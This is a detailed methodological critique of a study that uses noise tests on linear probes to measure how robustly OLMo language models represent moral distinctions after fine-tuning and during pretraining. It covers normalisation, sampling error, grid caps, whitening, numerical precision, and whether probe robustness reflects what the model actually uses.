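0.44 is about a third of 1.34, but 1.34 is in the units of the raw activations and 0.44 is in multiples of their RMS size. Converting a gap of 10 centimetres to about 4 inches gives a smaller number without making the gap smaller. The conversion to RMS units cut the averages of all three models by more than half, from 2.90 to 1.37, from 4.11 to 1.75 and from 4.63 to 1.87. We should expect the gap between them to shrink by about as much even if fine-tuning had no effect on the size of the activations.

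Ratios avoid this problem. The declarative model's critical noise was 29 per cent below that of the nearer of the other two models before normalisation, and 22 per cent below it afterwards. It was 37 per cent below that of the farther model before normalisation, and 27 per cent below it afterwards. By this measure, normalisation removes a little over a quarter of the gap, and the paper's result holds up better under this check than its author suggests.

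Even the ratios may overstate the effect of activation size, because they compare averages over layers. Later layers in this model have larger activations, so they tend to dominate the raw average, while normalisation weights the layers more equally. For example, suppose two models each have two layers, with activations of size 1 and 8. If the normalised critical noise is 2 at both layers of one model, but 2 at the first layer and 1 at the second layer of the other, the raw averages are 9 and 5, a gap of 44 per cent. The normalised averages are 2 and 1.5, a gap of 25 per cent. Normalisation shrinks the gap even though activation size is the same in both models. To find out how much activation size matters, a researcher would have to compare the models at each layer before averaging the ratios.

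The normalised result is also imprecise. Its interval only just excludes zero, and at the upper end the declarative model's critical noise would be about half that of the narrative model. The data therefore support lower noise tolerance after declarative training, but the size of the reduction remains largely uncertain.

### Was accuracy really the same?

The three peak accuracies differ by one sentence out of 96, but a test this small could not have detected a moderate difference, so "identical" accuracy here means only that the test found no difference. With 75 per cent accuracy on 96 sentences, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 percentage points either way. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise because they were all tested on the same sentences. Still, if two models gave different answers on 16 of the 96 sentences, the interval for the difference in accuracy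 would be about 8 points either way.

Accuracy was also flat only when the three fine-tuned models were compared with each other. The starting checkpoint had a peak accuracy of about 80 per cent, and all three models ended up five or six points below it. That gap is five or six sentences, which could be chance, and the three declines are not independent evidence, because the models share a starting point and a test set. At most, the experiment shows that accuracy ended up about the same whichever text the model trained on, not that fine-tuning left it unchanged.

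A more serious weakness is that the paper compares accuracy at the best layer with critical noise averaged over all layers. Two models can have equally accurate best layers but differ in accuracy at the other fifteen. Critical noise depends on clean accuracy as well as distance from the boundary, so lower accuracy at those other layers would lower the average critical noise.

A small drop in accuracy can lower critical noise considerably. If every activation lies one unit from the boundary, on the correct side for 72 of the 96 sentences, critical noise is 1.91. If six more sentences move to the wrong side and every distance stays the same, accuracy falls from 75 to 69 per cent and critical noise falls to 1.37, a drop of 28 per cent. That is almost the whole difference in raw units between the declarative model and the nearer of the other two. A model that misclassified six more sentences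 at a typical layer, but no more at its best layer, would produce the pattern in the table. Ordinary probing accuracy would have revealed this change if the paper had compared it at every layer.

This may not be what happened, but it is easy to check. According to the paper, the published results include a file for each of the three models that gives the probe's clean accuracy, accuracy at each noise level and critical noise for each layer. The check is to compare clean accuracy at the layers where only the declarative model has a dip. If it is the same in all three models, the difference must lie in the size of the margins. If it is lower in the declarative model, at least part of the result is an ordinary loss of accuracy.

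Accuracy in this experiment was also well below the near-ceiling level for which Reblitz-Richardson designed the noise test. The best probe was right three times out of four, so accuracy had plenty of room to rise or fall. Fine-tuning from a later checkpoint would have illustrated the paper's main argument better, because nearly every margin there is positive and any change in noise tolerance has to come from the size of the margins.

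The probes were also less accurate on these pairs than the word-counting classifier (75 per cent against 86 per cent), so they could have been detecting only the moral words. The paper argues that the probe detects "actual moral features at every layer", because the sentence pairs exclude shortcuts such as whether the text is about a person. The pairs may well exclude that shortcut, but they don't stop a classifier from relying on the moral words themselves.

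### How much could chance explain?

The published comparison uses one run per corpus, and Reblitz-Richardson did not fix the random seed for any of them. Several steps depend on random numbers, including the starting values of the LoRA weights and of each probe. Repeating the experiment with the same text and settings would therefore give somewhat different margins, and we don't know how different.

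Another experiment in the same paper gives a rough idea of how much these scores vary. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the noise test four times on a second set of sentence pairs, whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to "protect" someone or to "humiliate" them. Each repetition used a different split of training and test sentences. The standard deviation of mean critical noise was at most 0.84 at the two checkpoints that the paper compares. On the same five-level grid, the declarative model scored 1.31 below the control and 1.75 below the narrative model. If two scores each had a standard deviation of 0.84 and varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so neither gap would be especially surprising as chance variation.

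That comparison could err in either direction. The three fine-tuned models shared one division of the sentences, which should make the differences between them less noisy. But the four repetitions used the same language model checkpoints, so they don't include variation from fine-tuning. The exact calculation in the addendum removes the randomness of the noise draws but not that of the training runs. Its intervals can't account for the training randomness either, because variation between runs can't be estimated from a single run.

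Each model went through the noise test ten times, once every 100 steps, and these results could help show whether the final difference between the models was due to chance in the training of individual probes. If the declarative model's critical noise declined steadily and stayed below that of the others, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If the order of the models kept changing, the final reading would deserve little weight. Several complete runs per corpus would be better evidence and would not take long, since the paper's experiments took about six hours altogether on a laptop. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

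### Did memorised templates cause the difference?

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the declarative model tolerates less noise because memorising templates creates narrow features that separate moral from neutral sentences by a small margin. The declarative corpus repeats a few sentence patterns, and the model memorised them. Its training loss fell from 5.5 to 1.0, which means that the probability it typically gave the correct next token rose from about 0.4 to 37 per cent. On the stories, that probability rose only from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. Stories express moral content in many different ways, so the probe has to rely on features that are spread more widely and tolerate more noise.

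The loss is good evidence that the model learned the templates. The rest of the explanation is a hypothesis, since the experiment didn't vary memorisation while keeping other things constant. The explanation also requires that memorising sentences of the form "X is wrong" changed how the model represents the probe's sentences, which describe what people do, as in "She betrayed the woman". That is possible, because the same LoRA additions affect every input, but the noise test doesn't show that it happened.

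The corpora differ in length and in how many times the model went through them, as well as in moral style, although the paper calls them "matched". The declarative sentences are short, like those in the probing test, while the stories and Darwin's prose consist of longer passages. Nearly every declarative sentence is morally loaded, so telling moral from neutral sentences would hardly have helped the model predict the next word. Training on such text therefore does little to keep the model's representations of the two far apart, whether or not the text follows a template.

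An even simpler possibility is that the declarative model changed more than the others. Its loss fell by 4.5, against 0.6 for the control and 0.3 for the narrative model. It also gained five dips since the starting checkpoint, while the control gained two and the narrative model gained one. Three models are far too few to establish a relationship, but we would expect these figures if learning more from any narrow corpus reduced noise tolerance for properties that the corpus doesn't exercise. In that case, the narrative and control models would look robust mainly because fine-tuning had barely affected them.

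Three more runs could separate these explanations. The first would fill the same templates with statements that have no moral content, such as "Copper is a metal". If noise tolerance fell by as much, the moral content of the declarative corpus would be irrelevant. The second would express the same moral claims in varied wording. The third would continue training on the stories until the weights had changed as much as they did in the declarative run. If the narrative model then showed the same decline, the amount of change would explain the decline better than the templates would.

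Testing the existing models on other properties would help, even without new training runs. The paper already includes 210 sentence pairs for positive and negative sentiment and 210 for correct and incorrect grammar. If the declarative model's critical noise were also lower for those pairs, the fine-tuning would have affected its activations generally, and there would be no need for an explanation specific to moral language.

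## When is a change in noise tolerance only a change in scale or measurement?

The noise tolerance of the moral probes also changed before any fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the probes through the early part of OLMo-2 1B's pretraining. Accuracy soon levelled off, but critical noise kept falling for tens of thousands of steps. Almost all of that fall disappears when we express the noise relative to the size of the activations.

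### Pretraining over 37 checkpoints

Reblitz-Richardson tested 37 released checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, spaced 1,000 steps apart from step 0 to step 36,000, by which point the model had processed about 76 billion tokens. For each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained new probes for the 240 moral pairs and ran a noise test at all 16 layers. The first version of the paper used the noise grid that stops at 10. In the table, "early" means the five layers nearest the input and "late" means the five nearest the output.

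| Step | Mean accuracy | Mean σ*, all layers | Mean σ*, early | Mean σ*, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.728 | 7.81 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.941 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.954 | 6.12 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

The first version concluded that the early layers grow steadily more brittle while the late layers stay fully robust, and that accuracy does not show any of this.

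The revised version measures critical noise beyond 10, and the pattern at first looks even stronger. While accuracy stays near 0.95, mean critical noise falls from 18.3 to 4.7 by step 36,000, a drop of about three-quarters. Late layers tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. (Raising a cap can't lower an average, so the change from 6.12 to 4.7 at the last checkpoint must come from something else, such as finer measurement or retrained probes.)

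Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the analysis with RMS normalisation. Mean critical noise stays nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0, and the late layers' advantage shrinks to a factor of about 2. In the first version, Reblitz-Richardson had listed this check as one that could undercut the findings. That version also defended raw units on the ground that the scale is fixed within each measurement, which uses a single layer and checkpoint, but the conclusions compare measurements across layers and checkpoints.

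### Why the activations differ in size

A layer contains two blocks, attention and an MLP (a small network that processes each token separately), and each block adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it. The vector therefore tends to grow with depth, in this model about eightfold.

A rough calculation shows that this is unremarkable. Suppose every block adds a vector of the same length, and ignore the token's starting vector. There have been 2 additions after layer 1 and 32 after layer 16. If the additions point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it increases by a factor of 4. If they all point the same way, it increases by a factor of 16. When a representation scales up with everything else, its margin and raw critical noise grow by the same factor, even though its share of the activation stays constant.

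As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, activation size can differ between checkpoints as well as between layers, and the results suggest that it did. If each layer's activations had stayed the same size across checkpoints, dividing by that size would have preserved the layer's decline. Dividing the raw averages by the normalised ones gives a typical activation size of about 1.3 at the start of the decline and 0.3 at the end. These figures are only estimates, because a ratio of averages generally differs from an average of ratios, but they suggest that activations shrank about fourfold during training.

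The same shrinkage could explain another result in the paper. Reblitz-Richardson also tested the pairs whose moral meaning depends on context, and their mean critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000. The fall held up over four random seeds, which Reblitz-Richardson treats as confirmation. Repeating the test with new seeds guards against chance, but it can't rule out shrinkage, because all four runs used the same checkpoints and so shared any change in activation size.

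The paper's evidence from a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, is more limited. Critical noise in raw units was about 2 in its early layers and about 10, the cap, in its late layers, so the difference with depth appears in this model too. Mean critical noise rose from 2.68 at step 0 to 5.14 at step 353,000 and then stayed near 5.3, without the decline seen in the smaller model. However, only five checkpoints were tested for noise tolerance, none of them between those two steps, so the test could have missed a similar peak and decline.

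### Is relative noise the right unit?

The main argument for normalising concerns what the next block can detect. Many language models apply a step called RMSNorm to a vector before a block processes it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, here with $g$ for the learned multipliers:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}.$$

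The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of $x$ has its own multiplier, and $d$ is the number of entries. Multiplying $x$ by 8 also multiplies $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ by 8, so the result does not change. Such a block therefore gives the same output for an activation of size 1 with noise of size 0.1 as for an activation of size 8 with noise of size 0.8. Only the relative size of the noise matters, so RMS normalisation gives the fair comparison.

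OLMo-2 is built differently. According to its developers' paper, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), an earlier OLMo normalised the input to each block, whereas OLMo 2 normalises the output:

$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}(x)).$$

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calculated how much each part of the attention block adds to the running vector in OLMo-3 7B, which also normalises the block's output. Without this normalisation, the calculated total was about three times too large. With it, the total was 0.9999 times the actual value. Llama 3.1, which normalises the block's input instead, needed no such correction.

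We therefore have to check whether scale affects the output of each kind of block in OLMo-2. Attention compares vectors called queries and keys to decide how much each token draws on the others, then adds up vectors called values in those proportions. OLMo-2 applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys. If every token's activation becomes eight times larger, the proportions stay the same, the values become eight times larger, and the output normalisation removes the factor of 8. A change in scale shared by all tokens therefore doesn't affect the normalised output, but a difference in scale between tokens does, because a token with a larger activation contributes larger values to the sum.

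*Peri-LN* (2025), a study of where to place normalisation, says that normalising queries and keys serves the same role as normalising the block's input, apart from some details. This is nearly right for attention, but the MLP has no queries or keys, and in OLMo-2 it receives the unnormalised vector.

The MLP passes numbers through a curved function, $z/(1+e^{-z})$. Inputs of $-1$ and $+1$ come out as about $-0.27$ and $0.73$, so the first output is more than a third the size of the second. If both inputs are eight times larger, they come out as about $-0.003$ and $8.0$, and the first is negligible beside the second. Normalising the output can't restore the original ratio, because it rescales the whole vector together. OLMo-2's MLPs therefore respond partly to the absolute size of their inputs, so relative noise is a better unit for its attention than for its MLPs.

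Reblitz-Richardson also argues for raw units because they measure absolute tolerance. If a disturbance has the same size at every layer, late layers withstand it better, just as a loud voice carries better over a fixed level of static. This argument has some support because each layer adds to a running vector, which carries disturbances to the end of the network. If the blocks in between didn't react, equal disturbances added at layers 2 and 15 would arrive at the same size.

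A normalised critical noise of 14 corresponds to an average margin of about 3.5 times the activation's RMS size. An OLMo-2 1B activation has 2,048 entries, so its length is about 45 times its RMS size, and the margin is about 8 per cent of that length. This share stayed nearly constant from the start of the decline to its end. The moral distinction shrank along with the activation, so the fall in absolute tolerance is poor evidence that the model encoded the distinction less firmly, which is what the first version's word "brittle" suggests.

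### Grids, caps and floors

Even when noise is measured in the right unit, the procedure for finding critical noise can create patterns. At step 10,000, the revised paper reports an average of 44.0 for the late layers, based on four scores of 30 and one of 100. Because the grid rounds scores up, the real average could be anywhere from 14 to 44. A single layer with a real value just above 30 would be scored as 100 instead of 30, adding 14 to the reported average.

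A cap on the score can hide differences in noise tolerance. In the first version, every layer scored the maximum of 10 at step 4,000, so the layers looked identical, and the late layers stayed at 10 through step 36,000. Those scores show only that the late layers' critical noise never fell below 10. A late layer's true critical noise could have dropped from 60 to 12 without changing its score.

Caps can even reverse a comparison. Suppose one model's two layers have true critical noise of 40 and 2, and another model's both have 9. The first model has the higher average, 21 against 9. With a cap of 10, its average falls to 6, and the second model appears more robust. When Reblitz-Richardson re-analysed the three fine-tuned models, capped layers falsely reversed the sign of a difference. The closed-form calculation avoids this problem.

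At step 0, the late layers all scored 0.1, the lowest value available, but average accuracy was still below the test's threshold, so they had no meaningful critical noise. Their jump to 10 over the next 1,000 steps is therefore not evidence of a hundredfold gain in robustness. It would be more accurate to leave such cells blank.

Critical noise can also be low because accuracy is only moderately above the threshold to begin with. Probes for the context-dependent pairs level off at an accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.96 for the standard pairs. If every activation were one unit from the boundary, those accuracies alone would give critical noise of 2.07 and 3.62. Reblitz-Richardson raises this smaller margin above the threshold as a possible explanation for the fall in critical noise on the context-dependent pairs. It may explain why their critical noise is low, but not why it fell, because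 accuracy on those pairs rose slightly over the same period.

### Noise that is equal in every direction

The noise test adds equal noise in every direction, but activations vary more in some directions than in others. A model's activations might typically vary by 10 units along one direction and by 0.1 along another. Noise of size 1 is then a tenth of the typical variation in the first direction and ten times the typical variation in the second. A probe that relies on the second direction will look fragile, even though activations don't normally move that far along it. Dividing everything by a single RMS value doesn't change how much activations vary in one direction relative to another.

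How much this matters depends on the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured the unevenness with the participation ratio,

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of the principal directions of the activations. If the variance is equal in $k$ directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is $k$. For one set of activations it was 43 in OLMo-3 7B, 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.0 in Qwen2.5 7B, so in Qwen nearly all the variance lay along a single direction. One coordinate alone held 59 per cent of Qwen's variance and 32 per cent of Llama's, but the largest in OLMo-3 held only 1.4 per cent. In a model like Qwen, the RMS size may mostly reflect a few extreme coordinates that have nothing to do with the property under study. RMS normalisation is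 less risky for OLMo models, although the measurement was on OLMo-3 and not on the 1B model in the pretraining analysis.

An alternative is to shape the noise. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares three kinds of noise inside running networks: equal in every direction, scaled separately for each coordinate, and matched to how the coordinates vary together. All three have the same average variance per coordinate, so any difference in effect comes from the shape of the noise, not its strength. The pattern of joint variation is taken from how activations change when the input changes, so the noise reflects disturbances the network could encounter.

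For the moral probes, the corresponding control would be whitening, which Reblitz-Richardson has not run. Whitening rescales the activation space so that the activations vary by one unit in every direction. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the margin becomes

$$\gamma_{\text{white}} = \frac{y\,(w^\top h + b)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}},$$

the distance from the boundary measured in standard deviations of the probe's own score. Stretching or shrinking any direction no longer has an effect, provided that the probe's weights adjust to match.

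If the $\Sigma$ used for whitening includes the difference between moral and neutral sentences, whitened critical noise saturates just as accuracy does, because that difference is part of the variation in the denominator. Suppose that the two classes' scores are centred at $+m$ and $-m$ with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Doubling $m$ from 2 to 4 then raises whitened critical noise only from 3.50 to 3.82, and it cannot exceed about 3.95 for any $m$. Using only the variation within each class avoids this, and the same doubling raises critical noise from 7.8 to 15.8.

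Sample size is another obstacle to whitening. The standard moral pairs leave about 384 sentences for training, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 2,048 coordinates. At least 1,664 directions would show no variation, so whitening would have to divide by zero. A researcher would need many more sentences or would have to add a small constant to every variance. Scaling each coordinate separately needs much less data, and in Reblitz-Richardson's measurements it raised Qwen's participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 and Llama's from 1.5 to 89.

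### The same activations, a different probe

The shortage of sentences affects the probe too. With 384 training activations in 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can normally fit any labels whatever, and it can do so in infinitely many ways. Take a weight vector $w$ that classifies the training sentences perfectly, and a direction $u$ at right angles to all the training activations. Then

$$(w+u)^\top h_i + b = w^\top h_i + b$$

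for every training activation $h_i$, so the new probe gives exactly the same training scores. Its weight vector is longer, however, so its margins are narrower. If $w$ and $u$ both have length 1, every training margin shrinks by 29 per cent. A held-out activation usually has some component along $u$, so its score changes as well, in a way that the training data don't constrain. Critical noise comes from those held-out margins. Two probes with identical training results can therefore give one set of activations two different robustness profiles.

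Reblitz-Richardson did not fix the starting weights of the main pretraining probes, so which of the many possible probes each measurement used depended partly on chance. On OLMo-3 7B, where many layers reach accuracy close to 1.0, the layer with the highest accuracy changes with the probe's seed, according to the paper's revised appendix. The three extra runs on the context-dependent pairs each used a fixed seed, but both the starting weights and the split of the sentences changed between runs, so the spread in their results can't show how much the probe alone contributes.

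Activation size also affects how the probe trains. The optimiser Adam changes each weight by roughly the same amount per step, however large the activations are. With activations eight times larger, the probe's scores grow about eight times faster, so 50 passes effectively train the probe for longer on a late layer than on an early one. Rescaling the noise after training doesn't undo this. To rule this effect out, researchers have to normalise the activations before training the probe.

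### Numerical precision and batch size

Activations can also change when the model's weights and input stay the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of additions, which can change with the number of texts the model processes together (the batch size). The number format also matters, because 16-bit formats round much more coarsely than 32-bit ones. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on frozen probes for sentiment and spam in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each of 768 probes at one batch size and precision, then applied it to activations from the other settings.

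For probes that read the last token of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points in 1,392 comparisons, and only 0.076 per cent of individual classifications changed. In 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size alone altered none of 201,960 classifications.

Changing the batch size moved the activations by about 1 per cent of their length in bfloat16, the coarser of the two 16-bit formats, and by roughly an eighth of that in float16, which Reblitz-Richardson used for the OLMo models. Normalised critical noise in the pretraining analysis was about 14 times the RMS size of the activations, thousands of times larger than these rounding errors. Khatri did not test OLMo-2, but its rounding errors would have to be far larger than these to produce the trends in critical noise. Float16 can still fail outright, as it did with Gemma-3-4B, whose activations exceeded the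 largest number the format can hold, leaving most of the stored values unusable.

Probes are less stable when applied to text the model has generated. By the twentieth generated token, 2.8 per cent of classifications differed between settings. Most of these changes occurred because rounding made the model choose a different word, after which the two runs continued with different texts. Where the logged tokens matched, at most 0.15 per cent of classifications changed, compared with 12.9 per cent where they diverged. The moral probes avoid this problem because they are applied to fixed sentences.

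Much of the instability that did occur was not visible in the accuracy figures. At the twentieth token, accuracy changed by only 0.31 points on average, about a ninth of the share of classifications that changed, because nearly as many classifications went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Khatri trained each probe only once, so it is unknown whether a new random seed would have changed the results more than the change in arithmetic did.

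## Can a probe's noise tolerance tell us what the model uses?

If the declarative model's lower noise tolerance remains after every check on scale, seeds and clean accuracy, then its activations for moral and neutral sentences really do lie closer to the probe's boundary. That doesn't show that the model relies less on the moral distinction, because the noise test involves only the probe's score.

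### Two directions in the same space

The probe's score is $w^\top h + b$, so a change $\delta$ in the activation changes it by exactly $w^\top\delta$. For the model, we can pick one number from the output, such as the log-probability that the next word is "cruelly". Let $g$ be the gradient of that number, which lists how fast it changes as each entry of $h$ changes. For a small $\delta$,

$$\text{change in score} = w^\top\delta, \qquad \text{change in output} \approx g^\top\delta .$$

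Random noise of size $\sigma$ makes the output vary by about $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$, but critical noise doesn't depend on $g$. Training the probe doesn't introduce a dependence on $g$ either, because the training data consist only of activations and labels.

How much we can learn about $g$ from $w$ depends on the angle between them. If the angle is $\theta$, a step of length 1 along $w$ changes the output by about $\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so a step along one would move very little along the other. We have no reason to expect a trained probe's direction to be random with respect to the model, but we still have to measure the alignment.

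Even if $w$ and $g$ are perpendicular, the model may still use the moral distinction. Suppose the activation has two copies of the distinction, one in each of its first two coordinates. A probe might use only the first copy while the model uses only the second. Then $w$ and $g$ are perpendicular, and pushing the activation along $w$ doesn't change the output, although the output depends entirely on the distinction. To first order, the effect of the distinction on the output is $g^\top\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the average activations of moral and neutral sentences, while the probe needs only $w^\top\Delta$ to be large.

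### Three changes to a toy model

We can see how far noise tolerance and use can separate in a model with two coordinates. Let a concept $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $h_1 = c$, and let $h_2$ be an unrelated number. The upper part of the model computes

$$F(h) = a\,h_1 + b\,h_2 ,$$

with $a = 1$ at the start. (Here $b$ is a weight in the model; the probe's own constant is zero.) The best probe for $c$ looks only at $h_1$. Every margin is 1, accuracy is 100 per cent and critical noise is 3.95. Now consider three things that fine-tuning might do.

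**The model stops using the concept.** Fine-tuning sets $a$ to 0 and changes nothing else. The activations don't change, so a fresh probe and a frozen probe both give the same accuracy and critical noise as before. But the output is now $b\,h_2$, which doesn't depend on $c$.

**The signal shrinks and the model compensates.** Fine-tuning shrinks $h_1$ to $\pm 0.25$ and raises $a$ from 1 to 4. The output on clean inputs is unchanged, since $4 \times 0.25 = 1$. The probe's accuracy stays at 100 per cent, but its critical noise falls to a quarter of what it was. Noise in $h_1$ now has four times as much effect on the output.

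**The model gains a copy that it doesn't use.** Fine-tuning adds a third coordinate, $h_3 = c$, which doesn't affect the upper part's computation. A fresh probe combines both copies, so its margin and critical noise rise by a factor of $\sqrt2$. The model's output and the output's response to noise don't change. A frozen probe doesn't read the new copy, so its margin and critical noise would stay the same.

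| | Accuracy | σ* | Change in output when c flips | Output noise arriving through h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 3.95 | 2 | σ |
| Model stops using c | 100% | 3.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller signal, larger weight | 100% | 0.99 | 2 | 4σ |
| Unused copy added | 100% | 5.58 | 2 | σ |

The second change is the most relevant to the fine-tuning experiment because it lowers critical noise without changing how much the model relies on the concept. It also shows that sensitivity depends on the unit used to measure it. The output becomes four times as sensitive per unit of displacement along $h_1$, but its sensitivity per flip of the concept stays the same. A study that pushes activations by a fixed distance and one that swaps the concept would therefore reach different but correct conclusions about whether sensitivity had changed.

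This kind of compensation can happen automatically. If the whole activation shrinks and the next block normalises its input, the normalisation restores the original size.

Noise tolerance can be informative if we know more about the upper layers. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the layers below the cut, and we know that $a = 1$. If $h_1$ shrinks to $\pm0.25$, flipping the concept changes the output by only 0.5 instead of 2, so the narrower margin does correspond to a weaker effect. But this inference requires knowing $a$, which we have to determine from the model's output.

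### Perfect probes on inert units

The first and third changes rely on information that the model carries without using. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a complete network in which this happens. The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, $x = (i, j, k)$, and outputs their sum. It has three hidden units. The first adds $i$ and $j$, the second adds all three numbers in one step, and the third copies $k$. The network's output is the value of the second unit, and the other two units have output weights of zero. A probe that copies a unit's value still recovers $i+j$ from the first unit and $k$ from the third without error, which could wrongly suggest that the network adds $i$ and $j$ first and then adds $k$.

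For the input $(1, 2, 3)$, the hidden units are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. We then replace the first unit's value with 9, its value for the input $(4, 5, 6)$. The output stays at 6, but it would have changed to $9 + 3 = 12$ if the network had used this unit as the guess requires.

A noise test would be no better than the probe at showing what the model uses. Suppose the probe rounds the first unit's value to the nearest whole number, so it gives the right answer as long as the noise is smaller than 0.5. If we multiply the unit's input weights by 100 and have the probe divide by 100 before rounding, it tolerates noise of up to 50. Because the unit is inert, we can increase the probe's noise tolerance as much as we like this way without changing the model's outputs.

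The example shows that a successful probe can point to the wrong place and suggest the wrong algorithm. The network does use the first two numbers, $i$ and $j$, but through the second unit. Geiger and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the example isn't evidence of how often training produces such units.

### A decoder that ignores a direction

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for language models. They study unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model lose specified knowledge, and ask whether a model can stop revealing information that its activations still contain.

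They consider only the last step of the model, where a matrix $W$ called the decoder turns the final activation into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. A direction $v$ of length 1 is *ε-insensitive* if

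$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_i\,\bigl|(Wv)_i - \lambda\bigr| \le \varepsilon ,$$

which means that a unit step along $v$ changes every logit by the same amount $\lambda$, give or take $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, moving along $v$ has no effect on the model's predictions.

Let $S$ be the sensitive information, such as the answer to a question. The paper splits the activation into parts:

$$h = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi .$$

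Here $r_0$ is the average activation and $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for a given value of $S$. The remaining variation along $v$ is $\zeta$, and $\xi$ is everything perpendicular to $v$. The theorem assumes that $\zeta$ follows a normal distribution with variance $\tau^2$, and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both $S$ and the context $C$ (the prompt and the tokens so far). It then gives two bounds:

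$$I(S;h) \ge \tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. $Z$ is the next token, and $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power of $\mu_S$, which equals its variance if $\mu_S$ is normal. The first bound is about the information in the activation and doesn't involve the decoder. The second is about the information in the next token, and it goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

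For example, suppose $\mu_S$ is normal with variance 1, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The activation then contains at least 3.3 bits of information about $S$, while the next token contains at most about 0.00014 bits.

The argument for the first bound is that an observer who sees only the activation's position along $v$ sees $\mu_S$ plus noise, and can infer more about $S$ when the noise is smaller. The argument for the second is that changing $S$ moves the activation along $v$, which hardly changes the differences between logits.

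The assumptions are harder to accept than the conclusion. In the paper's set-up, the model computes $h$ from $C$ without any randomness. $C$ and $S$ therefore determine $\zeta$, so it can be independent of both only if it is always zero, which contradicts the assumption that its variance is positive. The quantity in the second bound is also zero for any such model, whatever its decoder, because $C$ determines the next-token probabilities.

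Fortunately, the part that matters here doesn't need these assumptions. A lemma in the same proof implies that if we move an activation a distance $t$ along $v$, the probabilities before and after differ by at most

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_h \,\|\, p_{h+tv}\bigr) \le \tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2 t^2 .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the left measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a step of length 2, it is at most 0.0002. A probe could still perfectly separate two groups of activations that lie 2 units apart along $v$.

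This also covers concepts with only two values, such as moral and neutral. If $\mu_S$ takes only two values, its entropy power is zero, so the paper's first lower bound on the information in the activation is also zero. The activation can still contain nearly one bit if the two values are far apart compared with the noise.

The theorem proves that a decoder *can* be insensitive to an informative direction. It doesn't model training, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning produces such a decoder. An exactly insensitive direction would be unusual in practice. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers, so requiring every logit to change by the same amount gives 32,000 equations with only 4,097 unknowns. Normally the only solution is $v = 0$. A small but non-zero $\varepsilon$ is a much weaker requirement, and Reisizadeh and colleagues go on to investigate empirically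 whether unlearning leads to one.

The theorem also covers only the final activation. For an activation at layer 10, later layers can combine a direction with others in ways that depend on the input, and later tokens can draw on the activation through attention. A direction might then have no effect on the next token but a large effect on the tenth token.

### Noise in the running model

In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) study how noise in a single layer of a running network affects its accuracy. They wanted to know which layers can tolerate the small random errors that analogue computer chips make in exchange for saving energy. They added normally distributed noise after one layer at a time in small image and speech classifiers and recorded each network's own accuracy.

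Their summary figure is the *midpoint noise level*, the noise at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its maximum to chance. It is similar to critical noise, but the two measures give different values. For a two-class probe whose margins are all 1, the midpoint noise level is 1.48, while critical noise, with its threshold of 60 per cent accuracy, is 3.95.

In the main experiments, Borras and colleagues also added the noise during training, so their results show what networks can learn to tolerate. In networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size, the average weights grew to between 13 and 51 times the size they reached when the researchers limited every weight to between $-1$ and 1. The larger weights made the signal larger relative to a fixed amount of noise, and the batch normalisation that followed removed the extra size before it could disturb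 later layers. Without batch normalisation, limiting the weights made little difference to their average size. These trained networks reverse the toy model's second change, since a layer can become more robust in raw units just by making its activations larger.

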